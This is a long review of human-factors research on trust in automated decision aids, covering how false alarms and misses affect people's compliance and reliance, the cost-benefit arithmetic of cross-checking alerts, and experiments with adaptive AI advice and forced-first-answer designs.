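- State what the designers built the aid to do and where it stops working well.
- Explain how the aid reached its advice, by showing intermediate results in a form that users can follow or by making the algorithm simpler. Lee and See suggest that a less capable aid may sometimes be the better choice if people understand it well enough to use it properly.
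- Train users in how reliable the aid should be and how conditions change this. Training also has to deal with what colleagues say about the aid.
- Repair trust after an error by explaining what went wrong and whether it will happen again.

The last item follows from Lee and See's account of faults. Trust falls after a temporary failure and then recovers. With a permanent fault, it keeps falling until operators understand the problem and learn to work around it. A true explanation could shorten either process. An apology that restores full trust in an aid with an unfixed fault would make calibration worse.

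### Can users judge reliability?

Designers would have less need of these tools if people could learn an aid's reliability simply by using it. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines two parts of this ability, sensitivity and calibration. Sensitivity here means that users' estimates rise and fall with the system's reliability, and is unrelated to a detector's d′. Calibration means that the estimates are close to the true figure. The researchers varied how much exposure people had to a decision support system and how noticeable its errors were.

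A user who rates a 70% reliable aid at 50% and a 90% reliable one at 65% is sensitive but poorly calibrated. These ratings are good enough for choosing the better aid, but not for deciding whether the chance of danger after an alert is above the cut-off, which depends on how bad each of the two errors would be.

Experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) show how such estimates develop. Students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser and, after each case, estimated the probability that its next classification would be correct. The adviser's reliability changed without warning, in one condition from 90% to 30% and back. On average, the estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The adviser's most recent result also strongly affected them. The estimates fit well with a model in which people adjust slowly by default and faster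 after a big surprise, though the students differed considerably.

These students saw the correct answer after every case, which operators often don't. When dangers are rare, even perfect feedback may teach operators little. For the detector with an 80% hit rate, a 40% false alarm rate and a 1% base rate, about one silence in 300 is a missed danger. A user who observes 100 silences has a 71% chance of seeing no miss. If the silences carried no information, the chance would still be 37%, so 100 silences without a miss are weak evidence that the detector works.

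Gradual deterioration is also hard to spot. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses data from 60 people who used aids that started out 75% or 90% reliable and lost 0%, 5% or 10% of reliability without notice. A simple calculation shows that even a perfect observer would often miss the smaller loss. An aid that is 90% reliable makes about 10 errors in 100 cases, and one that is 85% reliable makes about 15. Someone who counted every error and became suspicious at 15 would catch the decline only about 54% of the time, and would also become suspicious about 7% of the time when nothing had changed.

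Users are also more likely to notice false alarms, which interrupt them, than misses, which may leave no trace until something goes wrong. A display of past performance would therefore be most useful for misses, but those are the errors an organisation is least likely to have on record.

### An assistant that adjusts to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried a different response to poorly matched trust. Their assistant changed what it displayed according to how much the user trusted it, rather than changing that trust.

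Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants, all with at least an undergraduate degree, answered two-option school science questions and were right 67% of the time without the AI. Medical doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients and were right 74% of the time without it.

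Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, which let the researchers control its accuracy. One version was right 71% of the time and stated its confidence accurately. A second version, used only for the science questions, was overconfident and right 64% of the time. Each condition had 30 participants for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

The first experiment looked at problems where people's initial answer differed from the AI's, and compared the trust they had reported after the previous problem with whether they switched to the AI's answer. As trust rose, participants switched more often, so misuse went up and disuse went down. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

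The correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task and the AI. These figures overstate how well trust predicts individual decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all participants' decisions, grouped them by trust rating and correlated trust with each group's switching rate, which removes most of the variation between decisions. Pooling also mixes changes in each person's trust with lasting differences in trust between people.

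Higher misuse and lower disuse may also be a single effect, since someone who switches to the AI's answer more often will do so both when it is right and when it is wrong. Whether this does harm depends on whether the person or the AI is usually right when they disagree. If participants and the more accurate AI made independent errors on the science questions, the AI would be right in about 55% of disagreements, so neither always switching nor never switching would work well.

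In the next experiment, the assistant added three or four sentences in support of its answer whenever trust was 4 or lower. Participants then had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. At these moments of low trust, disuse was 13–31% lower than without explanations, and accuracy improved by 10–19%. In another experiment, the assistant gave reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. This reduced misuse at those moments by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Giving explanations on every problem helped less, and giving supporting ones every time made the doctors less accurate. Combining the two adaptive methods led to higher overall accuracy than using either one alone.

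Extra time may account for some of the benefit. When trust was high, a forced 10-second pause after the advice also reduced misuse, though it gave participants no new information. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help, but it appeared before the advice, so participants had no extra time to consider the advice.

The adaptive method also worked with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions. At moments of low or high trust, it raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8% and reduced the sum of the misuse and disuse rates from 83.5% to 68.2%. Subtracting each sum from 100 gives the gap between how often people switched to right advice and how often they switched to wrong advice. That gap grew from a very poor 16.5 percentage points to 31.8, a clear improvement.

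The fixed trust levels are a weakness for a designer of risky systems. A rating of 9 is too high for a poor adviser but may be reasonable for one that is far more accurate than the user, as Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge. Their main measure also gives misuse and disuse equal weight, which wouldn't suit a task where one error is 20 times as bad as the other. And the assistant responded to users' trust by trying to make them reconsider the advice, which is different from bringing their trust to the right level.

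An assistant in ordinary use would also need to estimate how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of doing this using information from earlier interactions, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. On new participants, the best method's estimates correlated with reported trust at only 0.51. None scored above 0.5 at identifying moments of low or high trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed moments and false detections. The system and the user also received the correct answer after every decision, an advantage that few workplaces could offer.

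## Third view: make checking easy and expected

On the third view, designers should work directly on what people do when advice arrives, by changing how much time they have to look at the evidence, how much effort looking takes, and whether it is an expected part of the job. Looking at the evidence before following or rejecting an aid's advice is called cross-checking. A screener cross-checks an alert by opening the bag, and a driver by looking at the road. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant made people reconsider its advice at chosen moments, and even a plain ten-second pause had some of the same effect. A designer can build in such moments without knowing how much anyone trusts the aid.

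Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, argue against using trust to influence what people do. Decades of research have identified what raises and lowers trust, but nobody can say which level of trust leads to which action. People may leave an aid they trust unused, as Lee and See noted, and they may also follow a poor aid they distrust, particularly when they are busy. Even with a perfect moment-to-moment measure of trust, a designer therefore couldn't predict what the person will do next.

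Compliance and reliance are easier to work with because researchers can observe them. But by the time a driver has ignored an alert, it is too late to help. Drnec and colleagues therefore want to study the decision just before the action, and hope to predict that decision from physiological signals. Such prediction is a research proposal and not yet a design method, but a designer can accept the argument for focusing on the decision without using it.

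### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) give the best-known explanation of unchecked advice that doesn't depend mainly on trust, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They review research on two problems that researchers had usually treated separately, and they argue that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little, so that performance suffers. It appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias is favouring an aid's output over information that contradicts it.

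An operator might fill in orders by hand while an automated aid monitors the gauges. The orders stop whenever the operator looks away, but the aid seems to be handling the gauges, so the operator concentrates on the orders. This usually causes no harm, but when the aid eventually misses a failure, nobody is watching the gauges. The operator may have a fairly low opinion of the aid, while a colleague who thinks more highly of it but has less to do may check the gauges every minute.

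If this account is right, giving people another task should change how often they check, even if the aid and what they know about it stay the same. An aid is also meant to reduce monitoring somewhat, since an operator who watches the gauges as closely as before gains little from it.

### What a check is worth

The decision rule for following an alert extends easily to checking. Let k be the cost of a check, including the value of whatever else the person could have done in that time, and suppose that a check always reveals the truth. As before, p is the chance of danger given the aid's output. Checking is the cheapest option if both of these hold:

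k < p × C_miss (checking costs less than holding back)

k < (1 − p) × C_FA (checking costs less than acting)

A check is worth most when p is at the cut-off between acting and holding back, and little when the aid's output is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong.

Low-cost checks can change which alert threshold is best. In the earlier two-threshold example, following everything cost 360 under the low threshold and 372 under the high one. If users instead check every alert, at 0.1 per check (a tenth of the cost of a needless action), the totals fall to about 101 and 318. The low threshold's total is now much lower because a false alert costs only a check, while a miss still costs 20. The low threshold keeps its advantage until a check costs about as much as a needless action.

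Checking cases where the aid stays silent is harder to justify. Under the low threshold, there are about 660 such cases, and only about three are dangerous. Checking them is worthwhile only if the loss from each check is less than about 0.1.

All this assumes that people will keep checking alerts when six out of seven are false. The cry wolf effect suggests they might not.

### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

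Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested this with 256 students. The students did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light was advice to send a container back for rework, and a green light was advice to let it pass. The system had the same hit rate (80%) and false alarm rate (40%) as the 100-case detector described earlier.

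The researchers produced PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 by raising the share of faulty containers from about 5% to about 82%. The NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41 over the same range. Each student worked at one of these levels, practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then saw the system's exact record. Students earned two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so a student with no other evidence did best by complying only if the PPV was above 0.5.

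| Experiment | Usual response at PPV 0.1 | At PPV 0.3 and 0.5 | At PPV 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No way to check | Ignore | Divided between ignoring and partly complying | Comply |
| 2. Check takes about 8 seconds | Check | Check | Check |
| 3. Check takes about 14 seconds | Check | Check | Check |
| 4. As in 2, with a third task | Ignore | Check | Comply |

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check the alerts. By the second half, they complied with about 16% of alerts at a PPV of 0.1 and with almost all of them at 0.7 and 0.9. At the three lower levels, the averages looked much like probability matching, but few individuals behaved that way. Of the 35 students at those levels, 16 ignored at least 90% of alerts, three followed nearly all of them, and 16 fell in between. Much of this cry wolf effect was sensible, because ignoring alerts earned the most points when the PPV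 was below 0.5.

In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image that showed a container's true state. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not place orders. Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 0.7, and even at 0.1 no student ignored 90% of alerts. Manzey and colleagues had expected the most checks at 0.5, where an alert is least useful for deciding what to do. As a result of the checking, students with the worst alerts made the best decisions about them, with 98% correct at a PPV of 0.1 compared with 82% at 0.7.

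The checks took time from the other task. At the three lower PPVs, students placed about 61 orders per block of 100 containers, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking, but the waste was probably small. At a PPV of 0.1, about 42 containers in 100 set off an alert and about four of those were faulty, so checking every alert earned about 17 points more than ignoring them all. Placing 14 fewer orders lost students 21 points. If the penalty for a miss had been five times as large, the same checks would have earned about 84 points more than ignoring the alerts.

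The third experiment made each check almost twice as long by adding a second reading. The 60 students checked slightly less overall, but the pattern across PPVs hardly changed, and only three of them ignored more than 80% of alerts.

In the fourth, another 60 students had the quicker check but also had to exchange coolant by working valves in a set order. Students with a PPV of 0.1 ignored most alerts, and those with a PPV of 0.7 complied with most without checking. Checking remained the main response only at 0.3 and 0.5, which is roughly what we would expect from the cost rule when time is more valuable.

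Workload also affected how often students checked green lights. In the second experiment, a fall in NPV from 0.98 to 0.93 raised the share they checked from almost none to about 40%. In the fourth, the same fall raised it only to about 9%.

These results support part of the third view. Being able to check made a large difference, and so did having time to do it, but making the check six seconds longer made little difference. If a designer shortens a check but fills the saved time with other work, people may therefore check less than before. The comparisons are limited because each is between separate experiments, and the last two experiments had only 12 students at each PPV. The base rate, PPV and NPV also changed together, so the data can't show which of them students were responding to.

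Students also treated the two kinds of error differently. Ignoring an alert at a PPV of 0.3 and complying with one at 0.7 carry the same 30% risk of being wrong, yet in the fourth experiment students checked much more often at 0.3, which is helpful if designers are worried about misses. The scoring penalised both errors equally, but students may have felt that missing a fault in a chemical plant was worse. Or people may find a mistake more forgivable when they have followed the aid's advice.

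When operators can't check an alert, Manzey and colleagues recommend telling them exactly what to do. If misses are much worse than false alarms, operators should be required to respond to every alert, as airlines usually require pilots to do with collision-avoidance warnings. This too shapes behaviour directly, because the operator no longer decides whether to respond.

### How often people check, and whether it lasts

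Schuler looked for similar patterns in a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. He distinguished cross-checking from "blind" compliance and reliance, in which people followed the aid without checking.

| Response | Average rate | Change when PPV (alerts) or NPV (silences) rises by 10 points | Articles with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied without checking | 44% | +7.4 points | 12 |
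| Cross-checked an alert | 59% | −5.2 points | 3 |
| Relied without checking | 60% | +8.9 points | 9 |
| Cross-checked a silence | 35% | −9.0 points | 2 |

People check less as the aid improves. The drop appears steeper when the aid gives no alert than when it gives one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). The first two averages add up to more than 100% because they come from different sets of studies.

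The last column is the main weakness because only three articles measured checking after alerts and only two measured it after silences. Many more reported how often people followed the aid. Some recorded only whether people agreed with it (for alerts, 74% of the time on average), so their data can't distinguish people who followed it without thinking from those who checked carefully first.

Schuler's fitted lines for following and checking cross at a PPV of about 70% and an NPV of about 60%. He interprets these as the points where people switch between the two, and notes that they are close to the 70% break-even figure for decision aids. The match is probably a coincidence, because the point at which checking stops being worthwhile depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm each error does. At a PPV of 70%, Manzey's students mostly checked under the lighter workload and mostly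 complied under the heavier one.

Averages over a whole experiment also hide changes during it. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an aid warned of people in four surveillance photos. To look at the photos, the students had to switch away from the tracking display. The aid was right 70% of the time when it gave a warning and 84% of the time when it didn't, but nobody told the students this.

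Over 100 ten-second trials, unchecked compliance rose from 29% in the first quarter to 54% in the last, and unchecked reliance rose from 44% to 65%. The number of students who followed more than 90% of alerts without looking rose from 4 to 16. Another 15 ended below 10%, which Schuler and Yang describe as extreme disuse. But a student who checked every alert would also score close to zero by their formula.

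The students seem to have gained from checking less. Their tracking scores rose by almost 30%, while their threat detection scores stayed about the same. But the detection score rewarded speed, so quick responses could make up for extra mistakes. A hospital or an airport would be less willing to accept more mistakes in exchange for speed, so designers there can't leave users to check only as much as they find convenient.

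### Making people think before they see the advice

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing measures, build the check into the order of work. One makes people wait before they see the advice, another shows it only on request, and a third asks for their own answer first. These measures are meant to get people to study the case first, so that a wrong suggestion sways them less.

Early results were encouraging. According to *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that asking people for their own answer first reduced misuse more than showing the advice immediately with an explanation. It also lowered reported trust. In another study, veterinary radiologists who recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often.

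Spillner and colleagues then got the opposite result. Their 298 online participants imagined working in a university support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of them. Half the participants saw its prediction from the start (one step), and the others answered before and after seeing it (two steps). Within each group, about half also saw an explanation.

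The two-step group accepted wrong predictions more often. Their estimated odds of doing so were about 1.6 times as high, with or without explanations. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on their own answer were more open to the AI's. They recommend two steps mainly during development, to study how users and an AI differ, and think one step may suit later use better.

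This is good evidence that a forced first answer doesn't reliably prevent misuse, but it's weaker evidence about risky work. There were only four wrong predictions and the stakes were imaginary. Participants also had no new evidence to consult before their second answer, only the same table of grades, so that answer wasn't much of a check.

Raees and Papangelis found that participants in 20 of the experiments they reviewed had to answer before seeing the advice, and that only 4 experiments presented the advice together with the task. If the order of work changes how often people accept wrong advice, much of what researchers know about misuse may not apply to products that display advice immediately.

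In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested the other variants. Participants judged whether two photos showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer. They asked in 27% of cases and were about as accurate overall as when the answer was always shown. They agreed with the advice more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they couldn't decide. Advice on request can therefore leave people most vulnerable to the AI's errors in the cases they find hardest.

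In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. The table shows the errors as shares of all decisions.

| Source of error | Advice shown at once | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| First answer matched the AI's error, so no advice appeared | – | 1.9% |
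| Total | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The difference in overall accuracy wasn't statistically reliable, but people judged the advice fairly well when it contradicted them. The published percentages imply that they switched to the advised answer about 59% of the time when it was right and only 16% of the time when it was wrong.

The design's weakness was errors that people shared with the AI. When the AI was wrong, people's own first answer was also wrong in about a quarter of cases, and nothing then prompted them to look again. Including these cases, people ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 2.8% of decisions under this design, compared with 2.1% when they saw the advice immediately.

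### Objections to forced checks

The obvious objection is that checking takes time, and a collision warning leaves no room for a first answer or a pause. Where there is time, designers could save the extra step for doubtful cases, and Spillner and colleagues suggest using it when confidence is low. But when the aid is confident and wrong, users would then not get the step that might have caught the mistake.

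Forced steps may also annoy people. The lower trust that Buçinca and colleagues recorded suggests that users think less of an aid that makes them work. A supporter of the third view can reply that decisions matter more than ratings, which is fair as long as users can't get around the design. The crew member got around the warship's alarm by silencing it, and users who must give their own answer first can type a random one to reach the advice sooner.

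Another worry is anchoring, in which people stick to the first answer they have seen or given. Asking people for their own answer first is meant to stop them from anchoring on the AI's, but they may anchor on their own instead. Kokje and colleagues' participants rejected about 41% of the AI's right answers that contradicted theirs. This did little harm overall, because they also rejected most of the wrong ones, and they finished slightly more accurate than if they had always switched to the AI's answer. The same stubbornness would do more harm with a less accurate user or a more accurate aid.

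The hardest objection is that checks become routine. At a PPV of 0.02, 49 checks in 50 find nothing, and a person may click through them without looking closely. The laboratory evidence is mixed. Schuler and Yang's students checked less as they gained experience, but the students in Manzey's second experiment did not, and ignored slightly fewer alerts in the second block than in the first.

Checking may have lasted at a PPV of 0.1 because a check usually showed that the alert was false and saved the student from a needless action. In Schuler and Yang's study, most alerts were right, so a check usually confirmed the alert. If so, checking may last longest where people can see that it changes their decisions. However, both studies involved less than half an hour of work after training, which is too short to show what happens over months of shifts.

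## Whether false alarms also weaken reliance on silence

Lowering an aid's threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses. If users respond to alerts and silences separately, as a rational user would in Meyer's analysis, this change will reduce compliance and increase reliance.

After twenty false alarms, a driver may decide that the system is no good and stop trusting its silence too, even though the low threshold that causes the false alarms also makes silence more dependable. A low threshold is then less useful than it looks, because users respond poorly to alerts and also keep doing the monitoring that the designer wanted the aid to take over.

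Testing whether false alarms weaken reliance on silence requires aids that are equally accurate when silent but raise different numbers of false alarms. Comparing an aid that raises many false alarms with one that misses many dangers shows which error weakens reliance more, but not whether false alarms weaken it at all.

### Thirty-two false alarms in eighty trials

In the early drone studies, each pilot typically encountered only two or three errors of the more common kind. Dixon and colleagues exposed 32 students to far more. Each student used a joystick to control a drifting target while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. On every 30-second trial, students had to press a key if the needle left a safe range. The range changed each time, and the needle left it on half the trials.

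One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid, which spoke a word when the needle left the range. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms in 80 trials. The fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed after each trial whether their response was correct. The table gives the share of trials on which students agreed with the aid.

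| Aid | True alert | False alarm | Correct silence | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | – | 93% | – |
| False-alarm-prone | 93% | 35% | 92% | – |
| Miss-prone | 100% | – | 82% | 5% |

Misses did not reduce compliance. After a true alert, students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, probably because they looked back at the gauge before answering. That was longer than the 0.91 seconds that students without an aid took to report a failure.

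The table shows almost no effect of false alarms on reliance, since students accepted 92% of the false-alarm-prone aid's silences and 93% of the perfect aid's. The evidence for an effect comes from the joystick task, where Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. On trials where nothing went wrong and the aid stayed silent, students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked significantly worse than those with the perfect aid. Neither aid missed a failure, so neither group had reason to look at the gauge before an alert. Dixon and colleagues concluded that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent. They also cite the earlier eye-tracking study, in which false alarms drew drone pilots' attention towards the gauges.

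These students apparently kept checking the gauge during silences and then agreed that nothing was wrong. Their decisions barely changed, but they were no longer free to attend to something else, which is the main benefit of silence for many monitoring aids. A researcher who counted only agreements would have missed this effect.

The students may also have looked at the gauge early because they were preparing for an alert, rather than because they distrusted the silence. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so students could be nearly certain that they would have an alert to judge. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the students were slow to decide after alerts. But the gauge was hard to read, so an early look may not have helped much. An aid that stays quiet for hours would give users less reason to prepare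 in this way.

The comparison with a perfect aid also differs from the choice designers face, which is whether to accept more false alarms in order to reduce misses. Average tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable, with about eight students in each group.

### The same silence with more false alarms

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, came closer to the comparison the question requires. Their 60 students looked at a blurred grid of nine digits for two seconds and judged whether it contained a 3. Half the grids did. Beforehand, a red cue indicated that there was a 3, or a green cue that there wasn't. Students gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and received feedback every time.

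Each student used one of four aids, all of which made both kinds of error. The first two in the table have the same NPV but different PPVs, and the other two have the same PPV but different NPVs. The error counts follow from the predictive values.

| Aid | False alarms per 100 grids | Misses per 100 grids | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 0.95, NPV 0.90 | 2 | 5 | 92% |
| PPV 0.75, NPV 0.90 | 15 | 4 | 81% |
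| PPV 0.90, NPV 0.95 | 5 | 2 | 92% |
| PPV 0.90, NPV 0.75 | 4 | 15 | 81% |

Wiczorek and colleagues measured reliance by how far a green cue raised students' threshold for reporting a target, compared with trials without cues. A green cue clearly raised the threshold when the PPV was 0.95 but had no reliable effect when it was 0.75, although the cue was right 90% of the time in both conditions and cut the chance of a target from 50% to 10%. Compliance, by contrast, was about as strong at an NPV of 0.75 as at 0.95.

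A reaction to the total number of errors can't easily explain this. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% in both pairs, so such a reaction should have reduced compliance in one pair as well as reliance in the other. But each aid had only 15 users, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the NPV on compliance.

Reliance may also have weakened but not disappeared. According to the full journal article on this experiment, published in 2014, green cues sped up students' correct reports that there was no target by 0.94 seconds when the PPV was 0.95 and by 0.42 seconds when it was 0.75. The smaller gain is about two and a half times its standard error, so students seem to have got some use from green cues even at the lower PPV.

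A green cue is also an explicit all-clear, whereas a collision warning system displays nothing when it detects no threat. People may respond differently to the two, so the result is most relevant to aids that announce "no threat".

### Studies with a different pattern

Rice's *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009) found that false alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, while misses reduced reliance a lot and compliance a little. Participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable. Rice and Hunt's *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009) used a similar search for enemy targets and concluded that only a model with more than one process of trust could explain people's responses.

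If a single level of trust determined both behaviours, an aid that got less compliance than another could not also get more reliance. The agreement rates in Dixon and colleagues' data suggest more than one process, even if we count only cases where the aid was right, though the researchers were cautious about ruling out a single process. Participants agreed less often with the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts than with the miss-prone aid's (93% against 100%), but more often with its silences (92% against 82%). A designer can therefore expect false alarms and misses to have different effects, even if each has some effect on both behaviours.

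Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that reliance was more easily reduced than compliance. Compliance fell by about 25% when PPV fell from 0.9 to 0.7, and reliance fell by about the same amount when NPV fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. Whether this shows a stronger reaction to misses depends on the scale. The share of alerts that were wrong tripled, from 10% to 30%, while the share of silences that were wrong rose by a factor of 3.5, from 2% to 7%. People who think about how often they will be wrong may have reacted about equally to both changes.

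Wickens and Colcombe's study seems to contradict Dixon and colleagues directly, because pilots did better with the alert that was more prone to false alarms. Their average tracking error was 244.7 with that alert and 273.7 with the other, which suggests that they watched the traffic display less when using the alert more prone to false alarms.

Wickens and Colcombe also compared how quickly pilots reacted to conflicts. A slow reaction to a conflict the alert had missed was a sign of reliance, and a fast reaction to one it had caught was a sign of compliance. With a simple on-off alert, reliance and compliance were both higher when the alert was more prone to false alarms.

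The two studies are compatible, because a lower threshold could increase reliance on silence overall even if false alarms weaken it. Lowering the threshold removed six of the ten misses, which gave pilots good reason to rely more on silence, and this benefit could outweigh any harm from six extra false alarms. The students with 32 false alarms got no such benefit, because Dixon and colleagues compared their aid with a perfect one, which had no misses to remove.

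Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to much lower thresholds. They also couldn't fully explain why pilots became so much better at telling conflicts from safe traffic. The pilots' d′ rose from 1.89 to 3.38, while the on-off alert's rose only from 1.33 to 1.54. A different group of 12 pilots used each threshold, in separate experiments, so some other difference between the groups may have contributed.

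### Are false alarms just easier to notice?

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so users may form a worse opinion of an aid with many false alarms and stop distinguishing between its alerts and its silences. If that is the whole explanation, false alarms should do no more harm than misses when both are equally easy to notice.

Rice and McCarley tested this in 2011 with a simulated baggage-screening task. Their aid gave every judgement as a text message at the start of the trial, and a second message gave feedback on the response. False alarms still led to worse performance and less use of the aid than misses did. In a second experiment, they presented the false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgements, and the difference between the effects of the two kinds of error shrank. How clearly a signal looks like a mistake may matter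 more to people than how conspicuous it is.

The results of Wiczorek and colleagues also count against the simple explanation, because their red and green cues were equally visible and students learned of every error. They suggest that people may still focus more on an aid's reports of danger, so that errors in those reports make a stronger impression.

Later experiments weaken the case that false alarms are generally more harmful than misses. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias matches their own*, tried to repeat the 2011 finding, again with baggage images. Participants reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, but neither response times nor accuracy showed that false alarms were more harmful in general.

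In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision avoidance task* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 participants monitored drones with an aid that was prone either to misses or to equally noticeable false alarms. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone one, so each type of error did more damage to the behaviour that Meyer's analysis links to it. Trust fell by similar amounts with both aids, so the loss of trust can't explain why people responded to them differently.

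This result suggests that when people can see both errors equally well, false alarms do not weaken reliance more than misses do. False alarms may still have reduced reliance somewhat, but less than misses did.

Another possible reason, suggested by Wiczorek and colleagues, is that people worry more about missing a danger than about responding needlessly, so any doubt about an aid makes them reluctant to rely on its silence. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) examined this in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification of alerts* with 72 students, who could give up 2 points for a second look at the grid. They described the task to half of the students as cancer screening with an alarm system, and to the other half as sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

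One of the aids had a PPV of 0.6 and an NPV of 0.8. Students who used it for "cancer screening" often rechecked both kinds of cue, while those who used it to "sort tissue" did so much less. Even when an aid's PPV and NPV were both 0.8, students rechecked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues. The scoring penalised both kinds of error equally, so the points alone gave them no reason to treat the cues differently.

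This is suggestive, but the overall pattern across aids, cues and descriptions was not statistically reliable. Much of the checking was also reasonable. A wrong answer left students 20 points worse off than a right one, so a conclusive second look was worth more than 2 points whenever the chance of error was above 10%. For a student who had learned nothing from the first look, that chance was at least 20% with every cue. Wiczorek and Meyer recommend using an NPV of at least 0.95 in future tests.

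If fear of misses is a large part of the explanation, making false alarms and misses equally visible will help less in dangerous work than in a laboratory game.

### When one aid's errors affect another

Cockpits, wards and control rooms usually have several alarms. According to system-wide trust theory, people treat a group of aids as one entity, so an unreliable aid lowers their trust in the others. In the experiment reported in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013), participants monitored eight gauges, each with its own aid. Seven aids were perfect, and one was right 70% of the time. Participants followed the perfect aids less whether the unreliable aid made false alarms or misses, but false alarms had the larger effect on both compliance with the perfect aids and reliance on them.

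Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, found a similar effect when participants monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. Participants trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other drone was unreliable. Some people may be more prone to this than others. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, looked for characteristics that would identify them.

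These findings conflict with the studies of automatic controllers in Lee and See's review, where distrust did not spread, possibly because the operators could tell more easily which controller was at fault. With eight gauges and eight similar aids, people may struggle to remember which aid keeps making errors, and distrusting all of them takes less effort.

False alarms from one aid may therefore also worsen people's responses to other aids. A lane warning that goes off at every patch of road repair could make a driver slower to respond to the collision warning. An engineer who sets each threshold separately would overlook this effect.

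### Choosing a threshold and showing the errors

The earlier two-threshold example shows roughly how much a loss of reliance could matter. When users always followed the system, the low threshold cost 360 and the high one 372. Suppose the extra false alarms now lead users to check half of the 660 silences under the low threshold, at a cost of 0.2 per check. The checks cost 66 and prevent misses that would have cost about 33, so the low threshold's total rises to about 393 and the high threshold becomes the better choice.

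The loss of 33 is still much smaller than the 320 that ignoring half the alerts added in the same example. The spillover would do similar damage only if each check did about as much harm as a needless action, in which case the checks would add almost 300. This could happen when looking at one gauge means neglecting several others. A designer should therefore test first how false alarms affect compliance, and then how much attention users take from their other work while the aid is silent.

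Less reliance can be useful when misses are dangerous and users should keep watching anyway. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* mentions a simulator study in which false alarms had a benefit over perfect warnings, because drivers who ignored the unreliable system were less affected when it missed something. But in the paper's own second experiment, participants ignored the warnings at both levels of reliability once false alarms were added to the misses. Drivers who ignore warnings are protected from the aid's misses but also lose the benefit of its true alerts.

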